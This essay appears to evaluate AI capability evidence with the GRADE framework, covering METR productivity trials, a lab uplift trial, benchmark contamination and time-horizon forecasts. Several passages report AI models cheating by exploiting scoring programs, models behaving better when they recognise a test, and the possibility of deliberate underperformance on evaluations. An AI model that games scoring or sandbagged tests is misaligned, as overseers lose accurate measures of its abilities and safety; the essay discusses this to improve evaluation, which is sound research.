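All of these ratings concern models that were current in summer 2025. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, according to its co-author at METR, and the results came out six months after it ended. Readers of the results will usually want to know about newer models.

METR's studies of software developers give some idea of how much difference a few months can make. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 contributors to major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own work, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI tools were allowed. Both the developers and outside experts expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to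 39% longer. The data came from February to June 2025.

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). It assigned tasks by the same method, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

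The point estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup in less than a year. The intervals from the two experiments both include slowdowns of 2% to 9%, so the results do not prove that the effect changed. METR nevertheless believes, mainly from conversations with participants, that AI tools now save developers more time than they did in early 2025.

METR also warns that its second experiment is unreliable, largely because AI had become so popular. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and found it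 hard to say how long any single task had taken.

The missing developers and tasks are probably those for which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks its estimates understate the true effect. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the kind of task and developer. Its author chose values that favour high speedups to see how much the selection could matter.

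Under GRADE, how much this problem matters depends on the claim. Selection that hides the largest savings gives little reason to doubt that late-2025 tools saved developers some time. The main weakness of the evidence for that claim is imprecision, since both intervals include no effect. The same selection is a serious risk of bias for the claim that the tools saved less than 20% of developers' time, because the missing tasks could have raised the average above 20%.

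These difficulties also affect the comparison in the laboratory trial. To create a group without language models, Hong and colleagues had to block even the AI summaries in search results. The "internet alone" condition is already unusual, and trials that use it will become harder to run and less like ordinary life.

### The same trial and later models

Someone might cite the laboratory trial to support a different claim, that language models on sale in late 2026 make novices less than twice as successful. Only the rating for indirectness would change. The trial's methods, its nine successes and its publication history have not changed, so the ratings for risk of bias, imprecision and publication bias would stay the same, and inconsistency still would not apply.

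Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a specific reason to think that it should. They and a colleague reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They looked closely at one planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the language model group as passing this step. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the models was therefore a larger obstacle than the first analysis had suggested, and lack of manual skill was a smaller one. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues think that later trials could find a larger benefit.

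Other changes since 2025 are harder to weigh. Novices may have become better at using language models. In the trial, 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. But safety classifiers on commercial models may block requests that the trial's models answered.

The trial still has some bearing on late-2026 models, because novices must still do the physical work themselves, and many failed at it. Taking off one level for indirectness seems the least a rater could justify. A rater who gave more weight to the reanalysis could take off two, as raters might for the covid-19 antibody trials after omicron. Either choice lowers the rating from low to very low.

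The case for rating the evidence down two levels is clear for models of 2028, because nobody can yet check whether those models make the mistakes that held novices back in 2025, or know what tools people will use with them.

| | Mid-2025 models | Models on sale in late 2026 | Models of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change | No change |
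| Inconsistency | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| Imprecision | Down two | Down two | Down two |
| Indirectness | No change | Down one | Down two |
| Final rating | Low | Very low | Very low |

The reductions add up to two levels for mid-2025 models, three for late-2026 models and four for 2028 models. GRADE has only three levels below high, so the claims about late-2026 and 2028 models both rate very low, even though the evidence for the 2028 claim is weaker. The mismatch argument predicts this problem, but much of it comes from the trial's small number of successes. If a trial of the same design had thousands of participants and an interval entirely below a doubling, its evidence would rate high for mid-2025 models, moderate for late-2026 models and low for 2028 models. The scale would then separate all three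 claims, although "low" seems generous for systems that nobody has built.

Even a larger trial's results would become outdated as new models came out. The trial's co-author at METR therefore proposes running a new trial about every six months, each covering several models, with quicker tests of every model between trials. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, so it would not work for models whose release can't be reversed.

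## Which GRADE domains carry over to AI capability tests?

Randomized trials of AI assistance are rare, and much of what assessors know about AI systems' abilities comes from capability tests. In a typical test, researchers give a model a set of tasks and report the percentage it completes. Raters can treat that percentage as an estimate, as the hypertension review treated prevalence, and use GRADE's domains to look for problems with it.

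Whether a domain carries over depends on how far the claim goes beyond the tasks in the test. The judgements below apply GRADE's rules to evidence its developers did not design them for, so other raters may reasonably disagree.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Faulty tasks and contamination are two common sources of bias in capability tests. A test is contaminated if the model saw its tasks or their answers during training.

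SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, had both. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from a pool of 1,699 problems. Three engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

Many faults survived this screening, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that the description did not. One test, for example, accepted only repairs containing a function with a particular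 name, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models had been exposed to test material before they were tested. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, yet the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, for 15 turns at a time. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's model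 did so for one problem when given only its identification number. These results do not show how many points the exposure added to the models' scores.

Faulty tests usually lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so their effect on certainty depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can solve at least 75% of problems like these, leaked answers are a reason to doubt it, but overly strict tests are not, because the score would be higher without them. If the claim is that the model solves fewer than 90%, overly strict tests are a reason to doubt it. GRADE's rule about the direction of a bias already covers both cases.

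OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the test. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which covered the test's 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34.1%).

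A pass rate of 80.3% means a model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, and copying may explain other passes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

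Mathematics tests have similar faults. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In June 2026 Epoch published a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at launch and now has 43.

Risk of bias therefore carries over as a domain, but raters cannot give a test a permanent rating. Unlike a well-run clinical trial, a capability test becomes less trustworthy as its answers spread online and enter training data. The same test may be sound for a model trained before the test came out and unsound for one trained a year later. Raters would have to judge each combination of model and test, and judge it again when someone finds new faults.

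### Weak elicitation and evaluation awareness

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and a low score may only mean that the elicitation was weak. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of whether language models can replace specialised machine-learning systems, describes an experiment in which Fatemi and colleagues asked a model questions about networks of points and links. They changed only how they put each network into words, and accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

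Small differences in procedure may also change how models rank against each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared some of its results with those of HELM, an earlier collection of test scores. On ten tests, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. On four others, which required models to write out an exact answer, the average was 0.25. This is probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues did not. The correlations are rough because only three models appeared in both projects.

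The nearest medical equivalent to weak elicitation is a trial in which patients took too little of the drug. Weak elicitation matters most for claims that a model *cannot* do something, because a model that succeeds despite it has still shown that it can. Raters assessing a "cannot" claim would need to know how many prompts the testers tried, which tools the model had and how long it could work. Even then, they could not rule out that a more skilled tester would succeed.

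Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort results. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that the rate at which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found that models misbehaved covertly less often when they were aware of the test, so a test of misbehaviour could make them look safer than they are. In a capability test, a model might recognise the test and deliberately do worse.

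Medical researchers face a related problem when patients know which treatment they are receiving, and a placebo often solves it. AI testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, but they have no reliable way to check whether a model still recognizes it as a test. They can look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning, but a model might recognize a test without writing anything about it. Finding few such signs is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test.

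### New checklists for bias

GRADE raters usually judge risk of bias with a standard checklist, such as Cochrane's tool for randomized trials. Rezaee argues that these clinical tools presuppose a study of a treatment's effect and do not suit comparisons between AI systems. The review replaces them with a new tool, SRB-6. Its six domains cover whether:

- researchers compared the system with a strong alternative
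- both systems had the same information
- both had the same computing budget
- the researchers checked for contamination
- the test measures what it is supposed to measure
- anyone other than the system's developers evaluated it

Rezaee applied SRB-6 to 43 studies, which gave 258 ratings. Of these, 32% were "low risk", 13% were "high risk" and 55% were "unclear". Of the studies, 88% did not address contamination, and 86% did not report enough to compare computing budgets. In 40%, only the developers had evaluated the system. Only three studies were rated low risk in at least four domains and high risk in none. All three either removed part of an existing system to see whether it mattered or independently re-analysed earlier work.

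These results reflect how fully the studies were reported more than how biased they were, since "unclear" means only that the study did not provide the information. Rezaee also made all the ratings alone, so nobody knows whether a second rater would have agreed. The tool would need changes before raters could use it on a single model's score, because its questions about rival systems would no longer apply and it has no domain for weak elicitation or evaluation awareness.

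Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, also found no suitable tool and built their own. Their systematic review covers 2,289 studies of routing, which is how AI systems choose which component, model or agent handles an input. They rated 38% of the comparative studies at high risk of bias. Their tool covers repeated runs and reproducibility, which SRB-6 leaves out, so the same study could get different ratings under the two tools. GRADE does not require a particular checklist, but reviewers of AI studies would need to agree on a common set of questions for their ratings to be comparable.

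### Imprecision

The imprecision domain needs the fewest changes. Chance affects scores more on tests with fewer tasks, and testers can calculate a confidence interval for a test of any size. If 500 problems are a random sample of a larger set, a score of 80.9% has a 95% interval from about 77% to 84%. Raters can check whether the interval crosses their threshold, as they would for a drug's effect.

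Test developers rarely provide the necessary figures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) drew on 29 experts to review 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the routing studies with empirical results that Mai and colleagues reviewed, 75% did not report repeated runs, although the same model can give different answers to the same question.

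A narrow interval can also give false reassurance, because its calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of the work in question. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of tests used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on easily available tasks. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how it would handle large numbers. Adding thousands of similar questions would narrow the interval without fixing this problem, which raters should consider under indirectness.

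METR's time horizon is a more complicated measure. METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes a skilled person, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve gives the model's chance of success as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The value *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The value *b* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour time horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself might take more or less time, since the measure refers only to human working time.

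The estimate is most reliable when the collection has many tasks both shorter and longer than *h*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Tasks this long are expensive to include because a skilled person needs at least two working days to complete one. When a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

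Suppose a model completes 90% of four-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 36 hours if *b* is 1 and 324 hours if *b* is 0.5. Researchers would need many long tasks to tell these two curves apart. METR accordingly considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. GRADE's use of thresholds helps because raters could have high certainty that a model's time horizon is longer than 8 hours and very low certainty that it is longer than 100.

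Statistics cannot settle every disagreement about a time horizon. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing score in a forbidden way, such as by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. The estimate is lower when these attempts count as failures than when they count as successes.

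The range from 11.3 to 270 hours comes from a choice about what to count as success, so it is not a confidence interval. GRADE raters define the outcome before they rate the evidence, so they would have to specify in the target claim how cheating is scored. An employer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do would count cheating as failure. Someone worried about AI systems breaking rules might want a separate figure for how often the model cheats.

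### Inconsistency

Two testers can get very different scores from the same model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both scores on the same day. It got the lower score with the standard software it uses for every developer's models. The higher score came from a set-up with OpenAI-designed features for managing the information the model keeps available while it works.

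The set-up credibly explains the difference between the two scores, so GRADE raters would treat them like subgroups in a drug review and rate a separate claim for each. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do when its developer supports it well.

Disagreement between tests of the same ability is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 tests and labelled each test with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. After dropping eight tests that were unreliable or no longer separated the models, they checked whether tests with the same label ranked the models similarly.

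Capability tests with the same label generally agreed with each other, but safety tests often did not. Many correlations among the tests of bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. A GRADE rater who saw this as unexplained inconsistency would lower certainty. Yet Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations do not prove that the tests are bad, because a safety concept can have several parts. For example, a model might refuse to help with fraud but answer questions about weapons. Drug trials that count deaths seldom have this difficulty, because they all measure the same outcome.

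Agreement between tests can also mislead. In the same study, two tests were more likely to rank models similarly if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a concept. In a regression that included both, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. Among pairs in which a language model scored only one of the two tests, sharing a concept did not increase the similarity. Two safety tests might therefore agree because they use the same kind of automated judge.

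GRADE's inconsistency domain carries over to AI capability tests, with an added question. In medicine, consistent results give raters no reason to lower certainty, but for AI, raters would also have to ask whether the tests are different enough for their agreement to be informative.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. GRADE has no separate domain for it, and medical raters usually do not need one. Outcomes such as deaths, strokes and broken bones need little interpretation. Raters already consider surrogate outcomes under indirectness and poor measurement under risk of bias, and researchers can follow patients long enough to learn whether a surrogate predicted the outcome.

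Many AI tests are supposed to measure something that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a construct and distinguishes it from a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook.

Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Its success would be reasonable evidence that it could also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, which anyone with the textbook could check. It would be much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, since expert reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. A claim needs stronger supporting evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

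Besides construct validity, their framework includes four other kinds: content validity (whether a test covers all the relevant cases), criterion validity (whether it agrees with an established standard), external validity (whether it applies in other settings) and consequential validity (whether its use has acceptable consequences). External validity closely resembles GRADE's indirectness, and so does much of content validity. Criterion validity resembles the link between a surrogate and a real outcome. Construct validity is the hardest to fit into GRADE, because raters have no real outcome to compare with a reasoning score.

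Test developers often give no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, including the developers' own suggestion that their design better captured what users want. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 articles, their agreement after allowing for chance was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

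BBQ, a test of social bias, shows that a test's name can mislead readers about what it measures. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model with a gender bias might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. Their method did support OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, as a measure of excessive refusal. However, they did not separate specific abilities from the general ability that may raise a model's scores on many tests.

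Raters could try to assess construct validity under indirectness, which would respect the GRADE Working Group's wish to avoid modified versions. But a test called a "bias test" looks like direct evidence about bias, so a rater comparing the question with the study might see no mismatch. A separate domain would make the rater ask for evidence that the test measures what it is named for.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks do not capture the risk itself.

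If construct validity is a separate domain, raters must avoid lowering certainty twice for the same fault. Construct validity would cover whether the score reflects the named ability on the tasks in the test. Indirectness would cover whether the result applies to other tasks, users and versions of the model, including systems not yet built. The extra domain is unnecessary when the score measures exactly what is claimed, as when the claim is only that a model answers 80% of the questions in a particular textbook.

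### Selective reporting

Companies that test a drug on patients usually have to register the trial, so reviewers have some chance of noticing missing results. AI developers can test a model privately on as many benchmarks as they like and announce only the results they choose.

A developer can have a good reason for leaving a test out. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified because it had found the test unsound. But a developer could also drop a test because its new model did badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent announcements of commercial models. A developer could raise that score by improving a model's reasoning and never publish a result that reflects bias more directly.

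Research papers show milder signs of selective reporting. Of the routing studies reviewed by Mai and colleagues, 71.7% reported effects on both quality and efficiency, while 21.8% reported quality alone. Studies in named journals or conferences claimed better quality more often than preprints did (78.8% versus 73.5%). This is consistent with venues preferring positive results, although better studies might also be easier to publish. Nearly half of all the studies reported at least one result that was mixed or worse than the alternative, so researchers did not omit every unfavorable result.

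Commercial funding is part of GRADE's usual warning sign for publication bias, but it would not help raters much with the leading models. Their developers pay for most of the tests in a launch announcement, so nearly every announcement would look suspicious. Raters would do better to ask who chose the tests, and whether they chose them before seeing the results. An outside organisation that runs the same tests on every new model and publishes every score removes most of the problem. Capability tests also have an advantage over drug trials, because outsiders can run a missing test themselves if the tasks are public and the model is still available.

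### Can anything raise the rating?

GRADE's three reasons for raising certainty apply only to evidence that starts below high certainty. A direct count of completed tasks under a stated set-up could reasonably start at high, as prognostic evidence does in some reviews, and then could not be raised. Raters who start capability scores lower would have to decide whether the three reasons make sense for them.

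A large effect is less convincing in a capability test than in medicine, because fairly ordinary changes can produce one. New wording changed accuracy by up to 61.8 points in the network experiment, and a new set-up added 37 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The pass rate on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, but the final figure included at least 56 broken tasks.

Contamination can also create an apparent advantage. Rezaee describes Tabula-8B, a language model adapted to make predictions from tables of data. Its developers reported that it beat specialised systems by 5 to 15 percentage points when it had few examples to learn from. Researchers later trained the same underlying model to follow general instructions, without any practice on tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy on classification tasks. They also found leaked test data that the usual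 checks had missed.

When a capability score jumps suddenly, raters should check for leaked tasks, cheating and changes in the set-up before they consider raising certainty. If testers have ruled these out with new, unpublished tasks and a constant set-up, a large jump is good evidence of a real improvement. Those safeguards would already have kept raters from lowering the rating, so raters would rarely need to add a level for the size of the jump.

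Scores that rise smoothly as developers use more data, more computing power and larger models resemble a dose-response gradient. This pattern supports the claim that scale improves the score. It is much weaker evidence that the test measures a particular ability, because larger models may also memorize more of their training data. Memorization could then be a hidden cause of the higher scores, like smoking in the coffee studies.

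A smooth relation between scale and scores on a safety test may even be a reason for doubt, because a larger model's better score might reflect greater general ability and have little to do with safety. Desai and colleagues found that several kinds of safety test, including tests of ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. Rezaee similarly argues that falling error rates in larger language models are not enough to show that these models will replace specialised systems, because the specialised systems may improve just as quickly.

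The best candidate for raising certainty is success despite weak elicitation, which corresponds to GRADE's third reason, confounding that works against the finding. A model that completes a task with a poor prompt, few tools and an overly strict test would probably do at least as well under better conditions. Raters could add a level for a claim that the model succeeds *at least* a certain percentage of the time, if they first ruled out contamination and cheating, which raise the score.

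### GRADE in a review of AI studies

Besides building a bias tool, Mai and colleagues adapted GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty to their review of routing studies and published a rating for each main finding. Most of their claims are about how research papers describe competing methods, so the review is a close precedent for rating AI evidence but not a direct test of GRADE on a single model's score.

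Mai and colleagues gave their best rating, moderate, to a descriptive claim about the literature, that most systems use only a few components or models for each input. They rated all the claims that compared methods low or very low. For example, they gave a low rating to the claim that papers on methods that blend several components inside a model more often claim better quality, and less often claim lower computing costs, than papers on methods that pick only a few. They rated it low because many studies had a high risk of bias and researchers had chosen their own points of comparison.

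The reviewers used inconsistency much as medical reviewers do. Across 20 families of methods, those that more often claimed better quality tended to claim computing savings less often, with a correlation of −0.54. Among studies in named journals and conferences, the correlation almost disappeared, at −0.13. That difference contributed to a very low rating. Imprecision was harder to assess. The studies used so many different tests and points of comparison that the reviewers could not calculate an average effect, so they counted how many studies claimed an improvement. That count gives every claimed improvement the same weight, whatever its size.

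The review is also inconsistent about where ratings start. Comparative claims start at low according to its methods section, but all ratings start at high according to the note to its table of ratings. The claim about blending components has two serious problems, which would lower it from high to its published rating of low. If it had started at low, any reduction would have made it very low, like the weaker comparisons below it in the table. The scale would then not have distinguished the review's best-supported comparison from its guesses, as expected under the mismatch argument.

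The ratings do not depend on starting at low, then, and the other comparisons would still be very low with the more generous start. For capability tests, the domains transfer as follows:

| Domain | Does it carry over? | What raters would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | With changes | Replace clinical checklists with questions about contamination, faulty tasks, elicitation, evaluation awareness and cheating; repeat the rating for each model |
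| Imprecision | Almost intact | Ask for repeated runs; use thresholds within the range that the tasks can measure |
| Inconsistency | With changes | Rate different set-ups separately; check that agreeing tests do not merely share a format |
| Indirectness | Almost intact | State the model version, set-up, tasks and users in the claim |
| Publication bias | With changes | Ask who chose the tests and when; give more weight to outside testers who publish every score |
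| Construct validity | Not a separate GRADE domain | Add it for claims about abilities that nobody can measure directly |
| Large effect | Not by itself | Rule out leaks, cheating and changes in the set-up first |
| Dose-response gradient | Only for claims about scale | Do not treat a smooth trend as proof of what a test measures |
| Bias against the finding | Yes, for "at least" claims | Rule out anything that could have inflated the score |

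## Can GRADE rate a claim about systems not yet built?

Nobody can test an AI system that does not exist yet, so all the evidence about it comes from earlier systems. GRADE raters account for that difference when they judge indirectness.

### How far can indirectness lower a rating?

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Someone might use that result to predict that models released a year from now will give such answers to more than 10% of the same questions, or to predict the same of models released ten years from now.

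If the study was sound, its count of harmful answers could start at high certainty. Next year's models will probably resemble today's, but developers may have fixed the problem, so a rater could reasonably lower the certainty by one or two levels. For models ten years away, lowering it by two levels is clearly justified. Many raters would want to lower it further, but two levels is the usual limit.

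A rater who takes two levels off each prediction rates both low. One other serious fault, such as a small sample, lowers both to very low. The evidence from the laboratory trial likewise had very low certainty for both late-2026 and 2028 models.

Raters also can't simply downgrade a claim more the further into the future it extends. If some AI model passes a certain test by 2027, then some model will have passed it by 2036, so certainty about the later deadline can never be lower than certainty about the earlier one. Raters need to ask whether future systems could differ from the tested ones in a way that moves the result across the threshold, as omicron's changed spike protein may have moved it for the covid-19 antibodies.

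### GRADE's guidance on mathematical models

Health bodies also make decisions about outcomes that nobody has observed. For example, toxicologists sometimes use models to estimate how poisonous a chemical would be before anyone has made it. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues) explains how to rate the output of such models. The approach grew out of a 2017 workshop, where specialists from many fields of health modelling agreed that all eight GRADE domains apply.

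Researchers first describe an ideal target model, the one that would best represent the situation they care about. It specifies the population, the exposures or treatments, the outcomes and the relationships between them. They do this before building a model or searching for existing ones, because otherwise the available data may determine what the model includes. They then compare real models with the ideal.

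Risk of bias has two parts, the credibility of the model and the certainty of the evidence for each input. The model's credibility depends on its structure and on how its developers calibrated and validated it. Raters assess the evidence for each input with the ordinary GRADE rules for its type.

Brozek and colleagues propose that the lowest-rated input should cap the rating for all the inputs together, but only if the model's output is sensitive to it. For example, if the results of a screening programme model depend heavily on the assumed rate of disease, and the evidence for that rate is of low certainty, the inputs together rate no higher than low. Poor evidence about the price of an appointment would not cap the rating if changing the price hardly affected the results.

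Raters assess indirectness twice, once for the inputs in relation to the model and once for the output in relation to the decision. Suppose a health agency wants to know whether long-term exposure to a chemical causes birth defects. Data on a similar chemical would be an indirect input. A model of short-term exposure would give an indirect output, even if all its data came from the chemical in question.

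Sometimes nobody knows enough to choose the best model, and researchers must use several. One group compared different mathematical models of the same HIV treatment programme, and all of them predicted that it could reduce new infections. When models disagree in ways that matter, raters look for an explanation and may lower the certainty rating if they can't find one. Brozek and colleagues warn against counting the same model more than once because it was run with different inputs.

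The guidance is only an outline. Brozek and colleagues call for better tools to judge credibility in each modelling field, and leave for later articles how to combine a model's credibility with the certainty of its inputs. They have no method yet for combining judgements about bias or indirectness across several models, and they do not specify how many levels an output can lose for indirectness. Raters therefore know the highest rating the inputs allow, but have little help deciding how far below it to rate an output.

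### A one-year forecast

METR's time horizons make it possible to try the guidance on AI. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours of skilled human work. One claim to rate is that within a year of that release some AI model will have a 50% time horizon above 167 hours, or one working month. A task must be a single piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of results, explains that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task.

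An ideal target model would represent the things that make AI systems better, such as computing power, training methods, the number of researchers and the help they get from AI. It would also represent how each of these affects the time horizon. Forecasters usually use something much simpler:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here *h₀* is the time horizon at the start, *t* is the number of days since then and *D* is the number of days the horizon takes to double. The formula uses elapsed time in place of all the causes of progress. It still counts as a model under Brozek and colleagues' definition, which includes simple equations that predict future events.

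The starting value is 12 hours and *t* is 365 days, which leaves the doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates of the doubling time depended on the period it looked at:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2027 | Above 167 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours | Yes |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | No |
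| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | No |

Time horizons would have to double at least every 96 days to pass 167 hours in time. Only the shortest of the three doubling times is fast enough, so the answer depends on which period is used.

Two other summaries of METR's data imply time horizons shorter than a working month. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, which would lead to 120 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a doubling every four months, which would lead to 96 hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025 before METR changed its tasks, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record.

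The most recent models are probably the best guide to next year's, but a trend fitted to a short period relies on fewer models, so one unusual model can change it. A longer period includes more models, but METR did not test those from before 2023 on its new tasks, so it could not directly compare growth on the old and new sets over the whole period.

### Is the formula credible?

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity as it neared a fixed date. It rejected a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But METR also notes that small changes in early data can greatly change the level at which such a curve flattens. The data therefore cannot show when growth will slow, or whether it will do so within a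 year.

Forecasters have reasons to expect a change in either direction. The post that estimates tenfold growth predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and can't keep doing so at the same rate once this training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget.

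Growth might instead speed up if AI helps to develop better AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

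According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had doubts about what this meant for the future. It warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

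### Rating the forecast

The ratings that follow apply the guidance to these figures, and another rater could reasonably choose differently.

The evidence for the starting value is fairly weak. For Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model in the series, the upper end of METR's interval was 2.3 times METR's estimate. If the same ratio holds for Opus 4.6, its time horizon could be as long as 28 hours, and even the 131-day trend would reach about 190 hours. But if the starting value were 20% lower, the fastest trend would reach only 165 hours, just under the threshold.

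An error of that size is quite possible. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the results for some recent models by up to 20%. The January doubling times predate the correction. If it lowered the end of a two-year trend by 20% and left the beginning unchanged, the 89-day doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days, and the forecast would fall from 206 to 184 hours. That is still above a working month, but it leaves less room for other errors.

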